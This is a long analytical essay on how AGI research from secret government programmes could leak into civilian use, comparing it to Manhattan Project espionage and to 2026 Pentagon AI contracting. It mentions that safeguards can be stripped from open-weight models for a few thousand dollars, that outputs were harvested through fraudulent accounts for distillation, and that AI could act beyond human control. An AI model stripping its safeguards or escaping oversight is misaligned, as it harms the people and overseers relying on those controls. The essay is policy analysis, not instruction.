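# Spillover of AGI research from secret state programmes into civilian use: benefit or hazard

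## What a state AGI programme is and what could spill over from it

Governments have run secret research programmes, most notably in nuclear physics and cryptography, and some of what they learned later reached companies, universities and the public. A government might one day treat advanced artificial intelligence the same way. If it did, the research might also spread into civilian use, where it could help people, endanger them, or both. For example, a single leak could give a laboratory a better way to control its systems and a criminal group a better way to break into a bank.

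No government has acknowledged a secret project to build artificial general intelligence, and as of December 2026 no outsider has publicly shown that one exists. Most claims about spillover from such a project are therefore inferences from other technologies or from today's commercial AI, and some are guesses.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (quoted by MeriTalk). Much of what worries people doesn't require AGI by either definition. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or AI acting beyond human control. A system could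 have one of these and still fail at plenty of ordinary office work.

A state programme is AI research that a government runs, or pays for and controls, and whose results are classified. The research can be done at a private company. A ministry that buys chatbot licences does not have a state programme, and neither does a science agency that funds AI research and publishes it.

Classification legally restricts information to people whom a government has cleared to see it. In practice, officials apply it imprecisely. Steve Feinberg, the Pentagon's second-in-command, complained in an October 2026 memo that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* summarises an Air Force notice from August that described hundreds of officials relying on old programs, frequent overclassification and a paper backlog of about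 140 million pages. A secret AI programme under the same rules would presumably restrict a good deal of harmless material and mislabel some that matters.

Spillover is any movement of a state programme's results into civilian hands, whether or not the state authorised it. A leak is unauthorised spillover, including through theft. Proliferation is growth in the number of actors who hold a dangerous capability. Spillover and proliferation can happen separately. If a rival intelligence service steals a model and keeps it to itself, the number of holders has grown, but nothing has reached civilians yet. If a programme publishes a technique for finding faults in software and nobody gains a weapon from it, there has been spillover without proliferation.

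### Forms a programme could take

People usually picture a state AGI programme as something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In such a project, the government directs the scientists and owns whatever they produce. The Manhattan Project had cost nearly $2 billion by 1946, about 0.3% of American GDP in the last war years. The boundary between state and civilians in this kind of project is mostly physical, with fences and guards.

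Looser arrangements have also worked. University of Pennsylvania academics built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, under a military contract. A government could merge the leading AI companies into one project, an idea with advocates and critics, or it could leave the companies as they are and have them do classified work.

That last arrangement is the closest to what the United States already does. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype military tools. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the prototypes became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including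 OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on classified networks.

None of this is a state AGI programme by the definition above. The companies adapt models they built for the open market, and the government does not direct their frontier research. But the arrangement already supplies much of what a programme would need: secure networks, contract terms and engineers used to military work.

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which companies would train military versions of their models on classified material. Until then, models in classified settings had only read such material to answer questions about it. The report, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, warned that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could become embedded in the models. The Decoder adds that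 the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, admit company staff only if they had security clearances, and test on unclassified data first.

When a company does the state's work, it has to keep that work separate from its other projects, even though the same engineer may know about both. The General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, has proposed a rule that could give the government broad ownership of modifications and other "Custom Development", with no corresponding rights for the company, according to Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*. If that rule took effect and a contract included it, a company that improved its model for the state might not be free to use the improvement in its commercial products, which would reduce lawful spillover. It is less clear that the rule would do much to stop engineers from reusing what they remember.

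### What a programme would hold and could lose

The least that could spill over from a programme is an existence proof, the knowledge that something can be done without knowledge of how. Nobody has to steal this knowledge, because a government reveals it by using a new capability where others can see the effects. A competitor who learns that the goal is reachable can then justify spending that previously looked like a gamble.

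Algorithmic insights are the next lightest. An algorithmic insight is knowledge of a method that gives more capability from the same computing power. The usual way to express the gain is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it:

*E = C × A*

Suppose a dangerous capability appears when effective compute reaches *E\**. An actor whose algorithms have efficiency *A* then needs computing power of *E\*/A*. If a leaked method triples *A*, the requirement falls to a third, and everyone who already owned between a third and all of the old amount can reach the capability without buying more chips. A short insight can be passed on in a conversation, but a longer one tends to depend on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and documents do not convey. Without it, a recipient could have a correct description and still fail for months.

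Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter the model without understanding how its makers trained it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, estimates that stripping the safeguards from one recent Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. A thief who took a state's weights would presumably pay a similar amount to do the same, plus the cost of the machines to run the model. If the Pentagon does train models on classified data, stolen weights would also contain the intelligence that went into them.

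Some of a model's abilities can also be copied without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The same committees write that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. This works on a commercial service with millions of customers, but there would be far less to harvest from a secret model with a few hundred cleared users, at least until the state deployed it more widely.

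Data and tools come next: training data, the simulated tasks on which developers train and test models, and the software that keeps thousands of chips working on one job. They save a recipient time, but the recipient still has to train a model. Hardware designs are the hardest to transfer, because a recipient needs factories to use them. Huawei and Cambricon still lag Nvidia, and China has not overcome its constraints in logic chips, memory chips and chipmaking equipment, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays CNBC's account of the China commission's 2026 report. Stolen designs would not solve these production problems.

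A programme would also hold test results and safety methods (ways to keep a system under control and to detect when it misbehaves). People who favour spillover mostly have the safety methods in mind. Releasing test results could help attackers as well as defenders, since both would learn, for example, that a particular model can help design a pathogen. A state can accumulate such results without doing any AGI research of its own. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a Washington Post report that US intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models. If they get it, the government will accumulate secret knowledge about civilian models.

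### Three dates

Whether spillover makes danger come "sooner" depends on which of three dates "sooner" refers to: when a dangerous capability first exists anywhere (first arrival), when it first exists outside the state (civilian arrival), or when many actors can obtain it (wide availability).

Spillover can change one of these dates without changing the others. In an invented case, a state programme reaches some capability in 2030, a company reaches it independently in 2033, and an open-weight model follows in 2035.

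| What happens | First arrival | Civilian arrival | Wide availability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No spillover | 2030 | 2033 | 2035 |
| In 2031 an employee takes the weights to one company, which guards them | 2030 | 2031 | 2035 |
| In 2031 the state publishes its method | 2030 | 2032 | 2033 |
| In 2033, after the company has succeeded, a cheaper training method leaks | 2030 | 2033 | 2034 |
| In 2028 an early insight leaks and a company uses it to overtake the state | 2029 | 2029 | 2035 |
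| The state releases only a safety method | 2030 | 2033 | 2035 |

In the last row, spillover does not change any dates, but it might still change how much harm the capability does once it is out. The second-to-last row is the only one in which spillover brings forward the date when the danger first exists anywhere.

Commercial AI gives a rough example of how quickly a capability can become widely available after it first reaches civilians. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, people had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. This example covers only one capability, and the comparison comes from a competitor of Zhipu, so the five-month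 interval should not be treated as fixed.

### What governments are doing in December 2026

American official language is now a poor guide to what agencies are doing. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that the new term marks no technical milestone. More important, the office's website now lists two officials and no other posts. Pentagon spokespeople also declined to confirm who runs Maven, the department's main AI system for command and intelligence. None of this is evidence of secret AGI research, but it leaves outsiders with less information to judge by if the office ever shifted from deploying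 models to building them.

The most explicit call for a state programme came in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress. Critics objected the same day that the evidence for an AGI race was weak. Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still explaining the idea to Axios (2025) the following February, when Congress wanted to outcompete China and had little interest in regulating the industry. No such programme has appeared in public since. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has chapters on China's use of data and on its bid to control AI "from wafer to weights".

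The Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department has run since November 2025, is sometimes mentioned alongside the Manhattan Project. It applies AI to scientific research, and the government announced it openly. Barnett Koven of Accenture Federal Services discussed it on ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*. He also compared defending classified AI environments to a race between guns and armour in which the cost of armour grows exponentially and the cost of guns grows linearly. His employer, a government contractor, sponsored the episode, but if he is even roughly right, it would get harder each year for a secret programme to protect its research.

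Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that coordinates federal work on AI, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as a research laboratory. The task force has 120 days to report to the president, which gives it until about 1 February 2027 if the count starts with the announcement. Its charter is known only from media reports. One item reported by the Hindustan Times bears directly on leaks, namely whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

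The Justice Department followed on 5 November with its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecutors and intelligence officers are thus starting to guard technology that the government does not own.

Much less is publicly known about China, and much of that comes from American bodies that see China as an adversary. The House committees say that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing support the leading Chinese developers. Chinese policy also includes military-civil fusion, a long-standing effort to move technology between civilian firms and the armed forces in both directions. The committees' report has an annex on Zhipu and the cyber arm of the Chinese military, and another annex that is classified,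 so the committees may know more than they have published. The China commission finds that the military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips, and that Chinese companies have used such chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia.

Unlike a secret programme, the visible Chinese effort currently uses state money to fund work that is published. The State Council, China's cabinet, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state-backed companies release their model weights for free. The committees read this as a plan to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. This openness could end, as Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. A secret Chinese project could also exist alongside the public one, and military-civil fusion would make it hard to recognise from outside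 because the same company could be working on both.

### A secret programme would start by taking things away

In AI, private firms do the most advanced research, and research has mostly flowed from civilians to the state, whereas in the nuclear case the government held the secrets and civilians waited for them.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much the department relies on commercial models. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused, labelled the company a supply chain risk and began to move its classified systems off Anthropic's models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, as saying that about 90% had moved by September 2026. He named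 ChatGPT and Grok as the replacements, so even when the department urgently needed a substitute, it chose other commercial models. It might conceivably have a better model that Maven's users aren't cleared to see, but it would be strange to withhold it from them.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home gets through work that would take four hours on government systems. The official was complaining that the government platform did not let them build agents or connect a model to an inbox. These missing features show slow deployment, but they are weak evidence of who has the best research.

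If the state has to get its starting material from companies, a secret programme would probably begin by withdrawing work that now circulates. Researchers would stop publishing, and companies might hold back models they would otherwise have sold. The programme's first effect on civilians would be a loss, which makes the net effect of any later spillover harder to measure. Suppose a company would have published a method in 2029, but the state classifies it that year and it leaks in 2031. The leak is spillover, and it looks like an acceleration to anyone who compares 2031 with 2030, but civilians got the method two years later than they would have without the programme.

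### How often governments have controlled important inventions

How likely is a state to end up in control of AGI at all? One place to start is the historical record. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways collected 27.5 important innovations dating from 1886 to 2023, picking kinds of technology that might resemble AGI: general-purpose technologies, ambitious goals that a scientific field set itself and reached, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Call an innovation government-controlled if the US government could take at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying it. With some adjustments to his coding, the count looks like this (the fractions arise because several actors shared some of the inventions):

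| Innovations | Cases | Under US government control | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| In other years | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costing over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Costing less | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

Frontier AI is expensive and relations between the United States and China are tense, so there is a case for giving more weight to the higher rows. Giving the expensive cases triple weight yields 31%. The adjustment is small because the 38% rests on only three inventions out of eight.

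The coding has drawn fair criticism. The aeroplane counts as free of government control because the Wright brothers had no government affiliation, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all built aircraft for the government in the Second World War. Decoding the human genome also counts as zero, although the US government started the Human Genome Project and paid for most of it. If each is one full case, recoding both as government-controlled raises the total to 9.7 of 27.5, or 35%. The list mixes broad fields such as nanotechnology with single laboratory results, and it leaves out CRISPR, the gene-editing method. The war years are also just one block of the twentieth century, so something other than war could explain the gap.

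The most fundamental objection is that it is unclear which stage of a technology counts as its invention. If the Wright brothers' work counts as the invention of aircraft, then the first neural networks, which scientists devised with little government involvement, count as the invention of AI, and the answer is already no. Defenders of the data reply that nobody knows which stage will be decisive for AGI, so it is reasonable to average over a mixture of stages. That may be reasonable, but the mixture is arbitrary, and so is the average. The data can support little more than a rough estimate of 20 to 40%.

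Two further facts limit what we can infer from that figure about a secret programme. First, government employees finished nearly four in five of the government-controlled inventions and contractors finished the rest, but today's AI expertise is in companies, so that ratio could easily reverse. Second, a government can control a project without keeping it secret. The US government paid for and directed ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and did most of that work in the open. The chance that the United States develops AGI first in a classified programme must be lower than the chance that it controls AGI at all, but the historical count doesn't show by how much.

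## How research gets out of a secret programme

If a government runs a secret AGI programme, its results could reach civilians in six ways. Officials could publish them, staff could leave with what they know, contractors could apply what they learned to work for civilian customers, a visible success could show that the goal is reachable, outsiders could study the programme's products, and someone could leak secrets. Outsiders might also make the same discoveries on their own, which isn't spillover but limits how long any secret matters.

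The Manhattan Project is the best-documented case for most of these channels, because historians have seen a good deal of both the American and the Soviet record. The recipient that gained most was the Soviet Union's own secret programme, so much of the evidence concerns proliferation to a rival government and only indirectly concerns civilians. The case still shows how well a heavily guarded project kept its secrets, and how much those secrets helped the people who got them.

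### Authorised publication

The state has more control over publication than over any other channel. Scientists write up their results, reviewers strike out whatever has to stay secret, and readers get an accurate but incomplete account. This can take anywhere from days to decades. The US government released its official account of the atomic bomb, the Smyth Report, on 12 August 1945 (some histories give the 11th), within a week of Hiroshima.

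Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) describes the contents of the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 public account of the bomb project. The report covered isotope separation (extracting the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs), building reactors and making plutonium. It left out some technical details, including implosion, the technique of crushing a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosives.

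General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and cared a great deal about security, commissioned the Smyth Report. He knew that his scientists would soon leave for universities and companies, where they would talk. Publishing the report made clear what they could discuss, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed the key secrets left out of it. Officials also thought that the public in a democracy ought to know about the bomb, and that the Soviets would learn most of the report's contents anyway.

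Groves believed that the valuable secrets were the most advanced technical details. His critics thought he had given away too much, because a general outline of the American route would save a competitor years. The historian Michael Gordin sides mostly with the critics. Soviet managers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the work. Ord thinks it was of little use to the Soviets, since their spies had already obtained much of it. Gordin and Ord could both be right, because Soviet intelligence presumably showed its stolen papers to very few people, whereas anyone could read the published book.

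The reviewers also made a mistake that helped the Soviet Union. The first release contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The reviewers had meant to leave this out, so they deleted the sentence from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

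For AI, a published method could be useful much sooner. A reader of the Smyth Report still needed reactors and separation plants, but a company that already has chips and a training team could try a new algorithm within weeks. The main obstacle would be official caution, along with the slow review that the American backlog of classified paper already illustrates. (The rules that governed nuclear declassification after the war are a separate matter.)

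### Staff who leave

Groves's worry about his scientists applies to any secret programme. An employee who leaves takes everything they remember with them, and a new employer can benefit within weeks. By Ord's figures, about 500,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at some point, partly because bad working conditions led to high turnover.

Few workers on the Manhattan Project could have described a bomb, because each person learned only what their own job required. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that this compartmentalisation served domestic as well as military purposes, since Groves wanted to keep scientists from seeing the whole project and Congress from discovering it. Compartmentalisation works well for a machine operator but badly for a chief designer, who has to know how the parts fit together. Threats of prosecution can stop a departing designer from handing over documents,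 but they can hardly stop the designer from steering a new employer away from an approach that has already failed.

The knowledge such people carry is partly tacit. The standard study of tacit knowledge in this field is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi. It draws on the historical record of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, and on the recollections of people who had designed them. Its definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, includes skill that people have not yet written down as well as skill that nobody could.

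MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons design. They therefore argue that if all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". The documents would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it.

The nuclear record gives only mixed support for the idea that stolen documents are worth much less than experienced staff. British scientists went home with first-hand experience from Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's bomb laboratory, while the Soviets relied mostly on documents. Yet the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, three years before Britain. Stalin's government had expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima, so resources may explain the Soviet lead better than either documents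 or experience.

A later experiment also suggests that people can write down much of the design. The Livermore laboratory picked three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, they succeeded on paper, but they did not have to build anything. Michael Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a would-be nuclear state needs besides a design, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. Much of the practical skill needed to build a weapon probably lies in those items.

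### How much of AI research fits in a file

More research can get out of a secret AGI programme than out of a secret nuclear one. A model's weights are a file, so a spy who copies them has the finished product and can make more copies, whereas a bomb design stolen from Los Alamos still had to be built. Training code, datasets, test results and records of failed experiments are files as well. Someone who copied all of them would have the programme's current capability and a good account of how it was developed.

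Skill in choosing what to try next is harder to copy. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, has described how doctoral students acquire "taste" in research problems by pitching ideas and watching whether their adviser's eyes light up or roll. Engineers who run large training jobs also learn to recognise when a run is going wrong and why, and the logs probably don't capture all of that knowledge. A recipient without such people could use a stolen model but might struggle to build its successor, in which case it would fall behind the leader again.

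Nobody has measured how large the tacit share is, and it depends on what the stolen model can do. If the model is itself a competent AI researcher, then whoever steals the weights also gets some of the skill that only people used to have.

### Contractors

A contractor receives classified requirements and perhaps classified data, and returns a working system. When the contract ends, its engineers still know which methods worked, its managers know what the state was willing to pay for, and it may still have the factories or computing clusters it used. Civilian customers benefit once the company moves people or tools to its ordinary products, which might take months for software and years for anything that needs new equipment.

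The Manhattan Project relied heavily on contractors. Ord puts the number of contractors' employees at its peak at slightly over 125,000 in June 1944, not counting several thousand military personnel. Most of the workforce did construction or ran plants, so the contractors could take away a great deal of engineering experience but very little knowledge of bomb design.

An AI contractor's civilian work could benefit from its secret work without anyone changing jobs, because the firms that do the secret work already build the leading civilian models. An engineer who learned on a classified project that an expensive approach fails could advise against it on a commercial one, and separate networks and ownership clauses would not prevent that.

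### A visible success

Ord counts the feasibility of the atomic bomb among the most important secrets, although it is a single bit of information. Before 1945, a government had to decide how much to spend without knowing whether any amount it could afford would be enough, and if it stopped short, it lost everything it had spent. He compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize.

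A simple calculation shows why one bit can matter so much. Let *V* be the value of success, *C* the cost of the project and *p* the chance that it succeeds at that cost. The project is worth starting when

*p × V > C*

If success would be worth five times the cost, the probability of success, *p*, has to exceed 20% for the project to be worthwhile. A government that puts its chances at 10% stays out. After a competitor succeeds in public, the same government might raise its estimate to 60%, which makes the project an easy decision even if nobody has told it anything about the method.

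Moscow behaved roughly like this, expanding its programme in 1942, when its spies reported that other countries were working on the bomb, and again right after Hiroshima. The effect also appeared at a smaller scale. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium is mixed evenly with a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. In 1940 they calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they did not have. In 1943 they learned from espionage that the Americans and British were working with natural uranium. Once they knew this was possible, they reconsidered the layout and almost immediately found the right one, with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator in a lattice.

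As soon as a state's success becomes known, other researchers learn that AGI can be built. The state can prevent this only by hiding the success, which rules out many uses of the technology. Secrecy can also expose a programme. Soviet scientists noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had disappeared from the journals and inferred that an American bomb project existed. Ord doubts that there was any realistic way to avoid this. A state that took over leading AI researchers would likewise have to explain why they had stopped publishing.

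A state can know that something is possible and still need many years to build it. After Hiroshima, France and China knew as well as the Soviet Union did that an atomic bomb would work, but they didn't test their first bombs until 1960 and 1964.

### Products that outsiders can study

Secret AI research can leak through use, because each answer an AI system gives shows a little of what it can do. If a state lets thousands of officials query a model, or sells a reduced version to the public, outsiders can probe its abilities and perhaps copy some of them through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Cyber tools are even more exposed, because a defender who notices an attack may find the attacker's software on the machine and reverse-engineer it. The Manhattan Project offers little evidence on this channel, since a bomb, unlike an AI system, destroys itself when used.

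Others can start copying a system as soon as the state deploys it. The state can slow them by limiting the number of users, logging every query and hiding the model's working so that users see only final answers. Each of these measures also makes the system less useful to officials, so pressure to relax them would probably grow as the system improved.

### Espionage and careless talk

The Manhattan Project's security officers handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached someone unauthorised, according to the official history quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. They also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for classified material.

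About 500,000 people passed through the Manhattan Project, and there was only roughly one investigated leak for every 330 of them. Most of the leaks were inadvertent. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

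The number is a poor measure of damage because it covers only what investigators noticed. They did not catch Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission and gave the Soviets detailed plans of the implosion bomb. British and American codebreakers identified him in 1949. Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees, but by one Soviet estimate they supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages, enough to describe machinery and plants in detail as well as general principles.

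The dates in Ord's account, set beside each other, show how long some of the main secrets lasted:

| Secret | When the Americans or British had it | When Moscow had it | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's MAUD report, which judged a bomb feasible | July 1941 | September 1941, in summary | 2 months |
| Plutonium could fuel a bomb | May 1940 in theory; early 1941 in the laboratory | March 1943 | 2 to 3 years |
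| Detailed implosion design | Tested July 1945 | By October 1945 | 3 months at most |

Britain had sent the MAUD report (first row) to Washington openly, as an ally, but Lyman Briggs, who then headed the American effort, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The Soviets may have read their stolen summary before the American physicists saw the results.

Security at the Manhattan Project failed partly because the FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and disliked each other. Groves later said his system had focused on leaks and indiscretions and much less on disloyalty. The project also needed the best physicists it could find, and quite a few of them sympathised with communism. Most of the spies acted from conviction, and when the Soviets approached scientists, they appealed to the good of the world more often than they offered money. AI researchers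 might pass on secrets out of nationalism, a belief in open science, or a desire for money, which is a stronger motive in companies.

Historians disagree about how much time the spying saved:

- Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. Richard Rhodes, on whose histories Ord relies heavily, says two, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 when they would otherwise have learned of it in August 1945.
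- David Holloway, who wrote the most thorough English-language history of the Soviet programme, thinks that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. That implies a saving of two to three years.
- Gordin doubts whether it saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously rechecked everything they received. He grants that it removed a lot of uncertainty.

These estimates are informed judgements, and none comes from a testable model. The Soviet scientists did check what they were given, because they had reason to believe that a failed test would mean execution. But checking a design is usually easier than inventing it, and they received the implosion design from two separate spies, which made a deliberate fake less likely. A saving of one to three years seems the most reasonable estimate.

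The stolen information also made control of the uranium supply less effective as a defence. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore. The poorer Soviet ore was adequate for making plutonium, so knowing the plutonium route let the Soviets get around much of the shortage. A leaked algorithm could weaken export controls on chips in the same way.

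AI companies have already reported insiders to the police. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a Google software engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for companies in China. Prosecutors later raised the charges to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, in an indictment that describes seven categories of secrets.

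A more recent case remains an unproven allegation. In a criminal complaint that a federal court unsealed in October 2026, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after it was installed, and that employees often discussed research and product plans in the room. The engineer is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, and the complaint does not allege spying. In a later filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help his own business prospects, a foreign government, or both.

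The lawyer for the man suspected of spying on OpenAI denies any foreign plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. He was free on bond by 25 November (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the recorder would have captured senior people explaining their ideas to each other, which is the kind of secret that compartmentalisation protects least well.

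Guarding the building would not be enough either, because employees can expose information outside it. In November 2026, American prosecutors charged a Russian man with gathering intelligence on employees of a Silicon Valley defence company. Boston 25 News' *Russian national accused of spying on employees of Silicon Valley defense and* reports that his handlers allegedly sent him to a coffee shop near the office to photograph laptop screens. This accusation is also untested in court.

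### Discovery without any leak

A leak after five months makes little difference if outsiders would have made the discovery themselves within six months. If a secret leaks after *L* years and outsiders would otherwise have discovered it after *R* years, the leak saves them *R − L* years, or no time if *R* is smaller than *L*. Estimating how much time espionage saved the Soviets therefore means estimating *R*, which nobody can observe once the leak has happened.

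The history of the atomic bomb shows that it can take others years or only days to reach a secret idea independently. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and over the next six years only one other person did. After the discovery of fission became public in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard's secret had lasted for years because fission, a necessary piece, was still unknown. Once fission was public, secrecy could do almost nothing to stop others from having the same idea.

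The Americans thought of a plutonium bomb in May 1940, the Germans in July and the British early the next year. The Soviets had excellent physicists but missed the idea until their spies reported it. The Americans spent two years without considering fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb requires, until the British explained the problem.

Graphite was the most consequential miss. German scientists wrongly measured it as a poor moderator, perhaps because their samples were impure, and never corrected the mistake. Fermi had obtained favourable results, but Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. The Soviets published theirs in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. So the people who most need a published result can overlook it for years if they believe they have already settled the question.

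AI has many more researchers working on similar problems than nuclear physics had in 1940, so *R* should be shorter for most ideas. *R* could still be long for an idea that everyone has tried once, badly, and abandoned.

### Would key ideas escape even a well-guarded AI project?

Ord expects that a secret AI project with security as strict as that of Los Alamos would still leak its ideas, at a rate similar to the atomic bomb project. Despite wartime secrecy, the key ideas behind the bomb reached the Soviets roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. If AI research leaked that quickly, competitors would be only just behind, and a developer who planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards would have almost no lead in which to do it. Ord concludes that safety work has to proceed alongside the rest of the research.

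Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that of all the countries interested in the bomb, only the Soviet Union spied on it with much success, and it had unusual advantages: established spy networks, educated sympathisers in many countries, and a wartime alliance with its target. He grants that the objection has some force, but guesses that spying will keep working for those who invest in it, and that a belief in open technology might win sympathisers as communism once did.

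His time range also makes the spies look slightly faster than they were. The idea of the plutonium bomb took almost three years to reach Moscow counting from the theory, or about two counting from the laboratory work. Any such range also leaves out the secrets that never leaked. Hatz (2025) recounts in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Katja Grace studied Szilard's campaign for secrecy and found its success limited or ambiguous. But Germany, the rival Szilard feared most, never learned that graphite worked as a reactor moderator.

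The argument is weakest where it assumes that leaked ideas produce close competitors. Moscow had detailed plans of the implosion bomb by October 1945 but didn't test a copy until August 1949, almost four years later. Scientific work, both theoretical and practical, took about 8% of the Manhattan Project's budget, while building facilities took two-thirds. A country that stole every idea would still have had to pay most of the other costs. If frontier AI depends mainly on enormous quantities of chips and power, a leader could have all its algorithmic insights leak and still stay a year or more ahead.

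Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the comparison: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the development. These differences mostly worsen the secrecy problem Ord describes, because companies hire internationally and were not built to keep military secrets, many more people have a use for what they know, and digital goods are easy to copy.

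The last difference could remove the four-year delay. Soviet engineers with a perfect description of the bomb still had to make plutonium, but a thief with a state's model weights would already have the finished system. The state's lead over the thief would last only from the model's completion until the theft, so it would depend on how well the programme guards its weights and depend little on how quickly ideas spread.

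## What past state research shows about secrecy and civilian use

The Manhattan Project was a single programme, and an unusually determined spy service was working against it. Economists have since studied secrecy and military research across thousands of ordinary inventions. They find that secrecy usually kept new ideas out of print and did some harm to civilian invention, and that military research money tends to stimulate civilian research. These findings are compatible, but the second is not evidence that secret research spreads, although people often cite it as such.

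### Inventions that the US government ordered secret

On 1 July 1940 Congress gave the Patent Office the power to order an invention kept secret if its disclosure might harm public safety or defence. An inventor who received an order could not appeal it, and from 1941 could go to prison for up to two years for discussing the invention without permission. The orders applied to private inventions as well as government-funded work. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, on roughly one in 25 applications. It cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, leaving fewer than 800 in force, most of them on nuclear energy.

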